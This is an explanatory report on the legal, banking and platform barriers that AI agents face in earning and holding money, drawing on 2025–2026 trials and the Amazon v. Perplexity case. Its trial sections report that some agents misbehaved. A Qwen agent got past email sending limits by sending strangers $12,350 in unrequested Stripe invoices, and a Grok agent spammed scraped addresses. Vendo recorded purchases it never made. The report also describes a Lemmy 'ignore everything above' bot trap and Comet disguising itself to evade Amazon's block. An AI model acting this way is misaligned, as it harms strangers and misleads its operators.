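# Legal, banking and platform barriers to AI agents earning and holding income independently

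## What does it mean for an AI agent to earn and hold income on its own?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment service. In *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales (2025) gives the example of a person asking an agent to arrange a holiday. The agent breaks the request into parts, chooses a destination, looks for rooms within the budget and books the flights through a browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as combining goals, tools and memory, and working with much less human oversight. The amount of oversight varies, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes products that do most tasks alone but still rely on a person for critical decisions.

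Some AI agents already bring in money. The company Listen Labs had an AI agent build and run an app called StyleFits, which took in $1,293 and spent $2,000 on advertising. Software cannot legally own money, so the $1,293 belonged to whoever held the accounts, even though in ordinary speech we would say the agent earned it.

An AI agent usually depends on an operator, the person or company that sets it up, runs it and can switch it off. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents keep running only as long as an operator supplies computing power and access to tools. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that a human behind every action holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Xu wants blockchains to replace that human, but the description holds whether or not one agrees with that proposal.

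In law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another, such as an estate agent. An AI agent is not automatically an agent in this sense. A legal person is a human, or an entity such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission describes this status, called legal personality, as a bundle of rights and duties whose contents vary. For example, a company has fewer rights than a human, and India has given a form of legal personality to temples. AI systems currently have no legal personality.

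### Controlling money, owning it and deciding how to spend it

A person with a salary owns the money in her account, can move it, and chooses what to buy with it. "Having an income" covers all three, but for an AI agent, some of these can be true without the others.

Control is the practical power to move money. English lawyers have had to define it closely because crypto tokens have no physical form. The law firm A&O Shearman summarises the Law Commission's definition as the ability to give or deny others access to a thing and to use it. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) explains that a person can get this ability by holding the private key (a secret code that authorises transactions), using a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves tokens by preset rules), or leaving the tokens with an exchange. The technology does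 not require the holder of a key to be human.

Legal title is ownership that a court will recognise. According to Justia's *legal title* entry, people can have title to property that they neither possess nor use. Conversely, a thief who copies a wallet's key has complete control but no title. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Report on Control of Digital Assets* is partly meant to help identify the owners of such assets, since holding the key does not settle who owns them. Simmons & Simmons' *Crypto View* quotes the Law Commission's conclusion that control plus intention can create a separate property interest, though it may be inferior to someone else's title. A holder must be a legal person to have even that lesser interest.

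Another question is who decides how the money is spent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a division in which the human user alone sets the goal and the AI agent is free to choose how to reach it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within months from an investment of $100,000. That user has made one decision and left perhaps thousands to the agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, doubt that the user controls even the goal. They argue that the goals an AI agent actually pursues come from its training, instructions and accumulated memory, and that nobody fully controls this combination.

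A more practical test for money is whether a person approves each payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI agent commerce, defines an "autonomous financial agent" as software that holds payment credentials and completes transactions without a human approving each one. A trading tool that waits for a human's approval does not qualify. The definition does not require the software to own anything. A product called an "agent" may not meet this definition. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a 2026 survey of ten crypto investment projects, found that the vast majority of the "agents" did not trade autonomously. One of them, TrueNorth, drafts trades and then needs the user's approval.

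Legislators have begun to name ownership and control separately. A bill summarised by the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from being recognised as an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts. Such a law could settle who owns the contents of a crypto wallet more easily than who can move them, because the wallet's key would still work.

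### Five arrangements

Five arrangements give a fuller account of how an AI agent might earn and hold income than the two models writers often use. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, describes those two as fully autonomous AI agents with their own wallets and delegated agents that act strictly as extensions of a named human. They leave out companies, which can own property and which software can run.

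1. **The AI agent uses its operator's accounts.** Bottleneck Labs gave the model GPT 5.6 Sol a real bank account and an app to sell for 24 hours, according to CodeKK's *AI Daily Digest* (2026), and the run ended $447 down.
2. **The AI agent runs the accounts of a company that people own and control.** The start-up Locus offers an AI agent that runs a customer's business on instructions sent by text message.
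3. **The AI agent runs a company in which no person takes decisions.** Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", which humans would own but an AI manager would run, using a digital certificate to sign contracts and dispose of assets.
4. **The AI agent alone holds the key to a crypto wallet.** Secure hardware can generate and seal a key so that not even the person who deployed the AI agent can extract it, as *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains; on Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, AI agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to fund their running costs.
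5. **The AI agent is itself the legal owner.** A $200 fee would belong to the AI agent as a company's takings belong to the company, which no legal system now allows.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who owns it in law | Who decides on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator's accounts | Operator and AI agent | Operator | Operator, or the AI agent within the operator's limits |
| 2. Company under human control | Company's officers and AI agent | Company | Company's officers, or the AI agent within their limits |
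| 3. Company with no human decisions | AI agent | Company | AI agent |
| 4. Sole key to a wallet | AI agent | Open to dispute, but not the AI agent | AI agent |
| 5. Legal owner | Depends on the law that creates the status | AI agent | Depends on the law that creates the status |

An AI agent's control over money and its legal ownership of that money can vary separately, so the five arrangements have no natural order from least to most free. An AI agent with the only key to a wallet controls its money more firmly than one that runs a company's accounts, but the company has clear title, which a court will protect. Legal ownership might also come with very little control. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017 and which depends on people to act for it. A legislature could put an AI agent's property in the hands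 of a trustee in much the same way. The four levels that Qu and colleagues describe do have a natural order, because they measure independence from any one human. At the lowest level a sponsor supplies everything, at the next the AI agent covers its own costs, and the upper levels add the ability to survive a shutdown and to change strategy.

An AI agent that holds a key can become an owner only if the law changes, however much the technology improves, and some US states have moved to prevent that change. By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs.

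The boundary between a company that people control and one that they don't is less clear. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a new company with AI agents that report their results. If the founder stops reading the reports and the work carries on, the company has in practice changed from arrangement 2 to arrangement 3, though its registration papers are the same. There are limits on paper, such as Delaware's requirement that a corporation's directors be natural persons. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) raises a similar worry about property in general, that the line between managing another's assets and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice".

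A wallet also gives less independence than its promoters suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls the result automation, because the AI agent can pay without waiting for approval but its operator can still shut down the servers it runs on. If the wallet's key were sealed, a shutdown would leave the money where neither the agent nor the operator could reach it.

### One $200 job, step by step

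Suppose a small shop's online checkout page breaks, and the owner offers $200 on a freelance marketplace to have it fixed. To take the job, an AI agent first has to register. The marketplace's terms may forbid automated accounts, the sign-up page may include a CAPTCHA (a test to tell humans from software), and the site may ask for a passport. Similar requirements existed in ancient Athens, where, as Hadfield and Koh note, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. They add that no equivalent registration exists yet for AI agents.

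Next, the two sides agree terms. The barrier at this stage is capacity to contract, because someone has to be the party who promises the repair. Skill matters most during the work itself, but the shop owner may be unwilling to hand over the server password, or the hosting company may send a login code to a phone that the AI agent does not have.

Payment involves financial firms, which must follow know-your-customer rules that legally require them to establish who a customer is before and while serving them. Fees are also a barrier to very small payments. Xu cites a minimum processing fee of $0.30 plus a percentage, which hardly matters on this $200 job but far exceeds a payment of a tenth of a cent. The AI agent also needs somewhere to keep the money. A bank account needs an account holder whom the bank will accept. A self-custody wallet, a crypto account controlled by whoever has its secret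 key, needs no such approval, but the shop owner probably wants to pay in dollars.

An AI agent that lives on its earnings must then buy more computing power. Qu and colleagues count it as self-funding when the revenue it can expect over some period at least covers its costs, or

$$R \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

where $R$ is the expected revenue, $M$ the cost of running the model, $T$ outside tools, $S$ rented servers, $F$ transaction fees and $W$ the waste from failed attempts. If the repair used $60 of model time, $10 of tools and servers, $5 of fees and $40 of false starts, $85 would be left. The formula has no separate term for finding customers, which is the cost that sank StyleFits: its advertising alone came to more than its revenue.

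The AI agent may have the $85 and still be unable to spend it, because a cloud provider may require a payment card and a verified account. Some sellers accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues give OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models, as an example. A protocol called x402 also lets software pay for a web resource with a stablecoin (a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value) as part of the web request.

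Tax is due on the income, and the tax authority needs a taxpayer with a tax identification number. Finally, the checkout page fails again a week later, and the shop owner wants the $200 back, plus compensation for lost sales. The barriers now affect the customer too, because the AI agent cannot be sued, owns nothing a court could seize and has no insurance. The shop owner has to find a person or company to pursue instead.

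The arrangement determines which of these steps cause trouble. If an AI agent uses its operator's accounts, the operator has already passed the identity checks and has a tax number on file. The remaining obstacles are mostly the marketplace's rules on automation and the repair itself, and the operator owns the $200 at the end. An AI agent with its own wallet and no person or company behind it could easily store the money, but would have trouble with almost every earlier step.

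### Which barriers are not about skill

A barrier is one of skill if a more capable model with the same documents and permissions would get past it. Examples include a botched repair and the problem Qu and colleagues describe in long tasks, where an AI agent builds on its own earlier mistakes until the result is useless. If the more capable model would also be stopped, the barrier is something else, such as a law, a site's terms, a missing document, a refusal, or a lack of assets to back a promise. A skilled human web developer with no passport, bank account or tax number would face several of these obstacles too.

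Some barriers both test a model's ability and enforce a rule. A CAPTCHA, for example, is a puzzle that enforces a website's rule against software. A better model may solve the puzzle, but the rule still applies, and the website can close the account when it finds out. A model skilled enough to forge a passport might pass an identity check, but that would be fraud.

Some permissions also depend on judgements about skill. A model can't by itself remove an operator's requirement to approve every payment, but operators usually impose this requirement because they fear what the software would do otherwise. *AESP* calls an AI agent that can drain a wallet on its own "an unacceptable liability". If models became reliable enough, many operators would presumably drop the requirement. A bank that isn't allowed to open accounts for customers who are not legal persons couldn't make the same choice.

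This matters for finding the binding barrier, the obstacle whose removal would by itself let an AI agent get further. If the agent cannot repair the checkout page, a bank account will not help it. If the page works but the marketplace withholds the $200 because nobody has passed the marketplace's identity check, better programming skills would not get the agent paid.

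## What stopped AI agents that were sent out to earn money?

Several groups have given AI agents real money and told them to make more. Most of these trials lasted one to three days, which is too short to measure how much an agent could earn, but they show where each agent got stuck. The trials also differ in how much paperwork people did beforehand, and those that gave the agent a working bank account reveal little about how hard it is to open one.

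### An iPhone app, a bank account and 24 hours

The fullest record comes from the July 2026 trial that lost $447, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The company built an AI agent called Saul on GPT 5.6 Sol and gave it GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already live on the App Store that works as a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul had an unlocked Mac mini with administrator credentials, unlimited use of the model, a new email address, $250 in a checking account at Meow and a $100 virtual Visa card from AgentCard, which makes cards for AI agents.

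褚 (2026), in *GPT-5.6当老板*, a Chinese account of the trial, adds that the team set up the App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's human compliance checks would not delay Saul. This was the first of the five arrangements, in which an AI agent uses its operator's accounts.

The short form of Saul's instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Under the harsher full version, which 褚 quotes, the company would close and its assets would be sold unless revenue and users grew significantly by the deadline, and any money left in the bank would count for nothing.

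After 24 hours and 1,129 tool calls, new revenue was $0 and the app had gone from 61 users to 66. The cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50, a loss of $99.50. The other $347.50 of the $447 headline figure is probably the cost of running the model. Bottleneck Labs counted that way in a later trial, where its reported loss of nearly $3,200 combined about $2,800 of model use with $360 of actual spending. If so, running Saul cost about three and a half times what it spent.

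Saul began well. It reviewed the cash, users, subscriptions and release status, and found several parts of the app to improve, citing the right places in the code. It then decided that finding users was a better use of a single day than more programming, and spent most of the remaining time looking for somewhere to advertise.

Bot detection closed off most of the free options. Saul could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and 褚 reports that one of its browser tools got it blocked on almost every website. Paid advertising failed because Saul kept getting authentication errors on Apple's and Meta's ad platforms.

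The filters can block an agent even when it has permission to post. Saul emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, and asked whether it could promote the app there. Roberts said yes within a few hours, but Cloudflare's Turnstile, a check similar to a CAPTCHA, stopped Saul from posting. Saul wrote to Roberts again, and he agreed to post the message himself.

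Saul also decided to buy users from TestFi, a service that supplies people to test apps, but had trouble paying the $99.50 fee. It created a virtual card through Meow but could not retrieve the security code because Meow's card-issuing interface was broken. Its AgentCard session had expired, and when it logged in again, it used the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through the payment processor Stripe. It found the Grasshopper Bank account behind Meow's service, but Bottleneck Labs had given it only Meow's software keys, not the bank login.

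Saul eventually emailed TestFi to explain the problem and ask to pay by direct transfer. TestFi agreed after three hours of correspondence, according to 褚, but the 24 hours ended before it was ready to send the app to its testers. The five new users must have come from somewhere else.

None of these payment failures came from a rule against AI agents. A broken interface and a missing password would have stopped a human assistant too, and the wrong email address was Saul's mistake.

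The purchase was a poor decision in any case. Saul tried to hire 50 testers in order to raise the user count, and it set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app, so Bottleneck Labs would have been paying people to become its customers. If the first card had worked, the trial might have ended with more users and even some revenue, but the business would have been no better off.

Saul also made errors unrelated to payments or filters. It sent bulk email to people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. Meanwhile, Chrome used up all the computer's memory. Saul did not detect the problem and lost three hours, an eighth of the trial, to the resulting crash.

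It is hard to know how much of this to blame on the model. Some of the online commenters whom 褚 quotes argued that the instruction practically encouraged Saul to spend its budget quickly and inflate its numbers. Others replied that Saul could have refused. Critics also pointed out that few human founders could reliably raise revenue in a day, and that a single run with nothing to compare it to shows only that one AI agent failed with one niche app. That seems right about the $0 in revenue, but the short deadline is a less convincing excuse for the memory crash, which a more attentive model could have prevented on the same computer.

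### Seven models and $12,431 in invoices

Bottleneck Labs then ran a longer trial with several of these obstacles removed, described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each of seven models got 72 hours, a Mac mini, an email address, $300 in a checking account, its own Stripe account for taking payments, and browsing tools that Bottleneck Labs describes as "captcha-proof". The models were told to make as much money as they could.

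None of the seven AI agents earned money from anyone else, though the one running on Grok 4.5 paid itself $5. Together they attracted 11 real visitors and no users, and their combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20.

This time the main difficulty was finding customers. Almost every agent paused itself for most of the trial, and the one running on the model Muse did so for more than 40 hours in a row. Saul took part again, still on GPT 5.6 Sol, and offered to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours, a service similar to the $200 checkout repair in the earlier example. Saul's first 20 messages got no replies.

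Others relied on sending many emails, and the seven agents sent 2,797 in all. The Grok agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. One recipient, who was getting about three messages a day, started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting them.

Two of the AI agents ran into their email providers' sending limits and got past them with Stripe, which emails each invoice to the person being billed. The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had been auditing public code projects without being asked, and it sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350. In its recorded reasoning, it described Stripe as "a legitimate workaround for delivery". The Grok agent sent another $81 of invoices. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided every invoice.

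Some of the work may have had value. One developer publicly recommended the Qwen agent's audit, although he did so in exchange for getting it free.

All seven AI agents could have accepted a payment, but no willing customer offered one. This is good evidence that a bank account and a way to take payments are not enough to earn money. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do with more time, because each model had only one run and a new business with no reputation rarely finds customers in three days. The invoices illustrate why websites and email providers limit automated accounts.

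### An AI agent with $4.75 and no identity to borrow

Bottleneck Labs lent its AI agents the accounts they needed. In another trial the operator apparently refused to do so, but the evidence is an email from the AI agent itself. On 2 September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier published *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, which included two emails he had received. The sender of the first, signed "Tenner", described itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

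Tenner wrote that it had 24 hours to raise the balance of its crypto wallet from $4.75 to $10, with a rented server and a limited budget for model use. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents, defeat identity checks, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

According to the letter, identity verification blocked Tenner "zero times in twenty hours", because something else always stopped it first. Its full tally was:

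- CAPTCHAs kept it off four servers of the social network Mastodon, most servers of the discussion network Lemmy, the newsletter site Substack, and two domain-name services, deSEC and FreeDNS.
- GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hacker News objected to its internet address, which belonged to a data centre. Hacker News did let it register, but then hid its posts from everyone else.
- One Lemmy server deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old.
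- Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr take about two days to settle a payment, which was too slow for a 24-hour deadline.
- Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which would not fit in the server's two gigabytes of memory alongside the rest of Tenner's software.

Tenner said in the first line of every post that it was an AI, but it complained that the filters treated declared AI agents exactly like undeclared ones.

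Tenner did find a task market built for AI agents. The market asked for no identity documents and accepted a wallet key that Tenner had generated thirty seconds earlier, but it was of little use to Tenner, which had only $4.75. Tenner calculated that the advertised rewards were about twice the money held in escrow. The only task that paid out quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50. Tenner reported no earnings and gave no closing balance.

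Email was only a partial barrier. Tenner set up an address without buying a domain or supplying a card or phone number, and reported that other servers accepted six of its seven outgoing messages. The seventh bounced because the sending server had no reverse DNS record, which links an internet address back to a name. Only the owner of the block of addresses can create that record, so Tenner could not have fixed the problem itself.

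The second email, which links to the same website, is a survey of Lemmy's sign-up forms. Of 257 servers that require an application, eight had a trap for language models in the form. The largest server's form includes an instruction for bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24+24. A language model may answer 48, which reveals it as a bot because human applicants skip the line. Another form's instruction is written in characters that people cannot see on the screen.

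This evidence may be unreliable. When a reader suggested that such letters might come from a person pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. The first email is also inconsistent. Tenner claims in the main text to be sending it from its own mail server, but according to a note at the bottom, another provider relayed it because most mail providers would not accept messages from Tenner's address.

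Even if every detail is true, the figure of zero identity checks is weak evidence that such checks don't stop AI agents. Tenner ruled out five payment and freelance platforms because of their settlement times, so it never got far enough for them to ask who it was. With a week instead of a day, it would probably have been asked for documents, and then its own rules would have stopped it. The tally is better evidence of the order in which agents meet obstacles. An AI agent needs an account somewhere to advertise a service, and Tenner mostly failed to get one.

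Two other self-reports, both thinly documented, put more weight on identity. *Can an AI Agent Make Money on Its Own?* describes a three-day attempt to turn $7 of cryptocurrency into $10,000. The AI agent submitted code for seven advertised bounties worth $3,102, built 12 products, wrote 60 pieces of promotional content and received $0. The post attributes this to identity checks, human code reviewers, a lack of distribution and long waits, and says coding was not the problem. But no bounty had paid out by the end of the three days, so it isn't clear that the code was good enough.

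The other comes from an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which spent a day looking for honest ways to make money online. In *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, posted under the name EmaadS, the agent concluded that "the gate is never the work, it's the trust". Its examples were identity checks, logins tied to a real human, payout accounts, an audience and existing sales relationships.

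This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tenner's letter. Tenner listed the places where it actually stopped, while the Opus agent assessed whole routes from doing the work to receiving the cash, and identity checks often come near the end.

### Shops where people handled the paperwork

AI agents have made money when people handled the formalities. In 2025 the organisers of AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models each operate a computer, told four of them to open competing merchandise stores. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's account, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the contestants received the details of an organiser named Adam for any step that required human verification.

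*Create your own merch store*, by AI Digest, reports that CAPTCHAs obstructed AI agents before any of them had sold a shirt. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked viewers to solve theirs, and viewers did, but OpenAI's o3 got stuck in an endless series of picture puzzles. Later, Reddit's automatic moderator removed all of o3's posts, and Hacker News locked it out. But Claude Opus 4 was able to post more than 25 advertisements on Telegraph, which publishes articles without verifying an email address.

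Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126 from 24 orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68 and o3 made $39, each from eight orders, and Gemini made $22 from four. An AI Digest summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives different order counts, including 40 for Opus and none for o3, but it carries a warning about inaccuracies. The organiser's final tally is more reliable, particularly because Opus later reported that it had misread its sales dashboard.

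Lack of skill was a serious obstacle for these 2025 models. Gemini wrote that a long series of software bugs had caused its slow start, but the human editors of its write-up added that most of these were its own misclicks. It also redesigned its product after viewers made up a story about a boom in bear-themed merchandise.

*Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, describes seven vending machines that AI agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking. Results were poor at first. Anthropic found that a single agent running its office shop "didn't work" financially, and added a second agent to manage the first.

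AI agents had apparently improved a good deal by June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could now run a vending machine much better than an AI agent. Petersson has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he was less confident about shops and cafés, where contractors, staff and city regulators make the work messier.

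An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, but the company holds the legal responsibility. Luna hired two full-time workers, and Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Petersson describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers, but if the shop fails to pay its staff, they have a claim against Andon Labs, not Luna. The company wrote that, for now, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

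An agent can still lose track of its work even when the paperwork is in order. Andon Labs had another AI agent, Vendo, buy supplies for a Fortune conference while about 25 of the magazine's journalists sent it requests. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had never made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

These projects also gave their AI agents easier access to customers. An office vending machine has potential buyers walking past it all day, and AI Village had an audience following the contest. Bottleneck Labs' seven AI agents had neither, and StyleFits had to pay for advertising to find customers. The sales at AI Village therefore shouldn't be credited entirely to Adam's identity details.

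The table compares the main trials. Each of the first four was a single run or contest, and none included a human attempting the same task with the same resources.

| Trial | Length | Papers and accounts people supplied | Income | First obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, GPT 5.6 Sol | 24 hours | Existing app, App Store access, bank account, card | $0 | Bot detection and login errors on marketing sites |
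| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | 72 hours | Bank and Stripe accounts | $0 from customers | Finding customers, then limits on email |
| Tenner's letter to Schneier | 20 hours reported, of 24 | No identity; a server and a crypto wallet | None reported | CAPTCHAs and distrust of its internet address |
| AI Village, four models | About three weeks | An organiser's details for verification | Profits of $126, $68, $39 and $22 | CAPTCHAs, which viewers solved for two models |
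| Andon Market, Luna | Continuing in June 2026 | Andon Labs as legal employer | Lichtenberg gives no total | Physical work, which needed human staff |

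## Why do websites and marketplaces turn AI agents away?

The checks websites use to keep out spammers usually block honest AI agents too, because the checks detect software and both are software. Most of the obstacles Saul and Tenner met were checks of this kind. An applicant on a freelance marketplace may face five checks in a row, and must also accept terms of service that often forbid automation.

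### The checks on a new account

Before a visitor types anything, the website, or a security company working for it, first checks the internet address the request comes from and what the browser reports about itself. Requests from data centres, where AI agents tend to run, start with a poor reputation because spammers rent servers there to run thousands of browsers cheaply.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that an IP address can carry the reputation of whoever used it before, and that it is often unclear which of a cloud company's customers is using it. The browser's description of itself is no more reliable, since any program can copy another's. Copying can be innocent. For example, an AI agent that controls Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, may report itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

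These filters estimate whether software is sending the request, not whether the request is harmful. The security company Cloudflare gives each request a bot score. Lee reports in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's own browsing service, which openly identifies itself, always scores 1, meaning the traffic is certainly automated. That score is correct, but a spammer's script could get the same one.

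The second barrier is often a CAPTCHA. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three 2025 models on Google's picture puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worse largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. Newer models presumably do better, but CAPTCHAs don't distinguish harmless software from harmful software.

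The site then sends a code to the applicant's email address or phone. Entering the code shows that the applicant controls the mailbox or number, and requiring it makes fake accounts expensive to create in bulk. A new AI agent usually has no phone and a mailbox with no history, so it resembles a spammer's fake account. The freelance marketplace Upwork also uses CAPTCHAs at sensitive moments such as sign-in and phone verification.

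Sites that pay out money often ask for an identity document and a selfie. They compare the selfie with the photograph on the document and check for signs of a live person. A person who runs an agent can use her own passport and face, but the account is then hers and she is responsible for what happens on it. An AI agent applying alone could pass only with a forged or borrowed document, so the site is right to refuse it.

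Sites continue to monitor accounts after sign-up, checking how fast they act, how many messages they send and how similar those messages are. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* treats any tool that performs actions "faster or more frequently than a human could" as a bot, and says that even non-malicious tools can lead to a warning or a ban. An AI agent that read a hundred job adverts in a minute and wrote careful proposals for the best ten would meet that definition. Suspicion of automated accounts is sometimes justified, as it probably was in the case of the Grok agent that emailed job seekers.

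### What the terms forbid

An AI agent that passes all these checks may still be breaking the site's rules. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for short online tasks, has some of the strictest. Its *Participation Agreement* requires whoever registers to be at least 18 and to "have authority to bind yourself or the company you represent". An AI agent could at most register on behalf of a person or company, which would then hold the account.

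Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* also bans automated answers, because a task completed by a bot is "not human intelligence". The company may close the account and keep the unpaid earnings. Even a perfect answer from an AI agent would break this rule, because the customer is paying for human judgement.

Upwork is more flexible and lets freelancers use generative AI in their work. According to Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS*, however, they may not present the output as their own, particularly if the client has prohibited AI. Tools that automate the account itself need an approved API key, a credential that lets software connect to Upwork directly.

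In July 2026 Upwork also began a limited trial that lets invited users connect outside AI agents to their accounts. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes three levels of permission. The agent can read without asking, and it can draft proposals and messages that the user confirms before they take effect. The highest level covers binding actions, and the agent cannot finalise a contract or move money on its own. If the $200 checkout repair were advertised on Upwork, an agent could find the job, write the proposal and fix the page, but its operator would have to accept the contract and withdraw the money.

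eBay's rules depend on permission. Its user agreement has named AI agents since 20 February 2026. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new wording, which bars "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries "to place orders without human review", unless eBay agrees. (An LLM is a large language model.) These examples concern buying, but the clause also covers "other automated means" in general, so an AI agent that wanted to sell on eBay would need permission too.

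eBay had already added several AI companies by name, including Perplexity and Anthropic, to its robots.txt file, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. A robots.txt file tells visiting software which pages to leave alone, but it is only a request. The user agreement gives eBay something to enforce.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US court case on what a website can do about an unwelcome AI agent involves Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things there.

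In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on Amazon's behalf, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote that Perplexity had placed customers' orders through its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and had agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet operating in its store while identifying itself as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports, citing Amazon's complaint, that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours.

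Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

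On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It held that Amazon's refusal probably made Perplexity's access unauthorised even if the customers had allowed it. Ticong reports in *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* that the judge also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way.

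The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold during the appeal and then cancelled it on 4 August 2026. Its decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's own browser then contacts Amazon.

According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the judges reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that this word means a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

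This reasoning would give much less protection to an AI agent that works alone. Tenner ran on a rented server and contacted websites directly rather than through a user's browser. The court contrasted Comet with an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. Cooley notes that the judges left open whether greater autonomy or more direct communication would change the result. If a court found unauthorised access in a case like Tenner's, the operator would be the obvious defendant, since the judges treated the software as a tool.

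The Ninth Circuit also left websites free to enforce their terms of service as contracts, which can be a serious threat. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which won an appeals ruling under the CFAA over its collection of public LinkedIn pages. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

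Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is now back in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If that accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the fact the ruling depended on.

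Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told Muse's users in a notice that the access breached conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is relying there on its contract with the customer, who could presumably lose her account over something her AI agent did.

### Security, advertising and competition

Amazon's first stated reason is security. Kaba cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email. In the letter, Amazon also complains about the cost of investigating disguised traffic and says Comet makes shopping worse because it may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

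Accountability is another reason. Meta says that Muse asks its user to approve every transaction. Daodu (2026) points out in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that this safeguard operates only inside Muse, so Amazon can't verify who is buying or whether that person agreed. This matters to a shop if the charge is later disputed.

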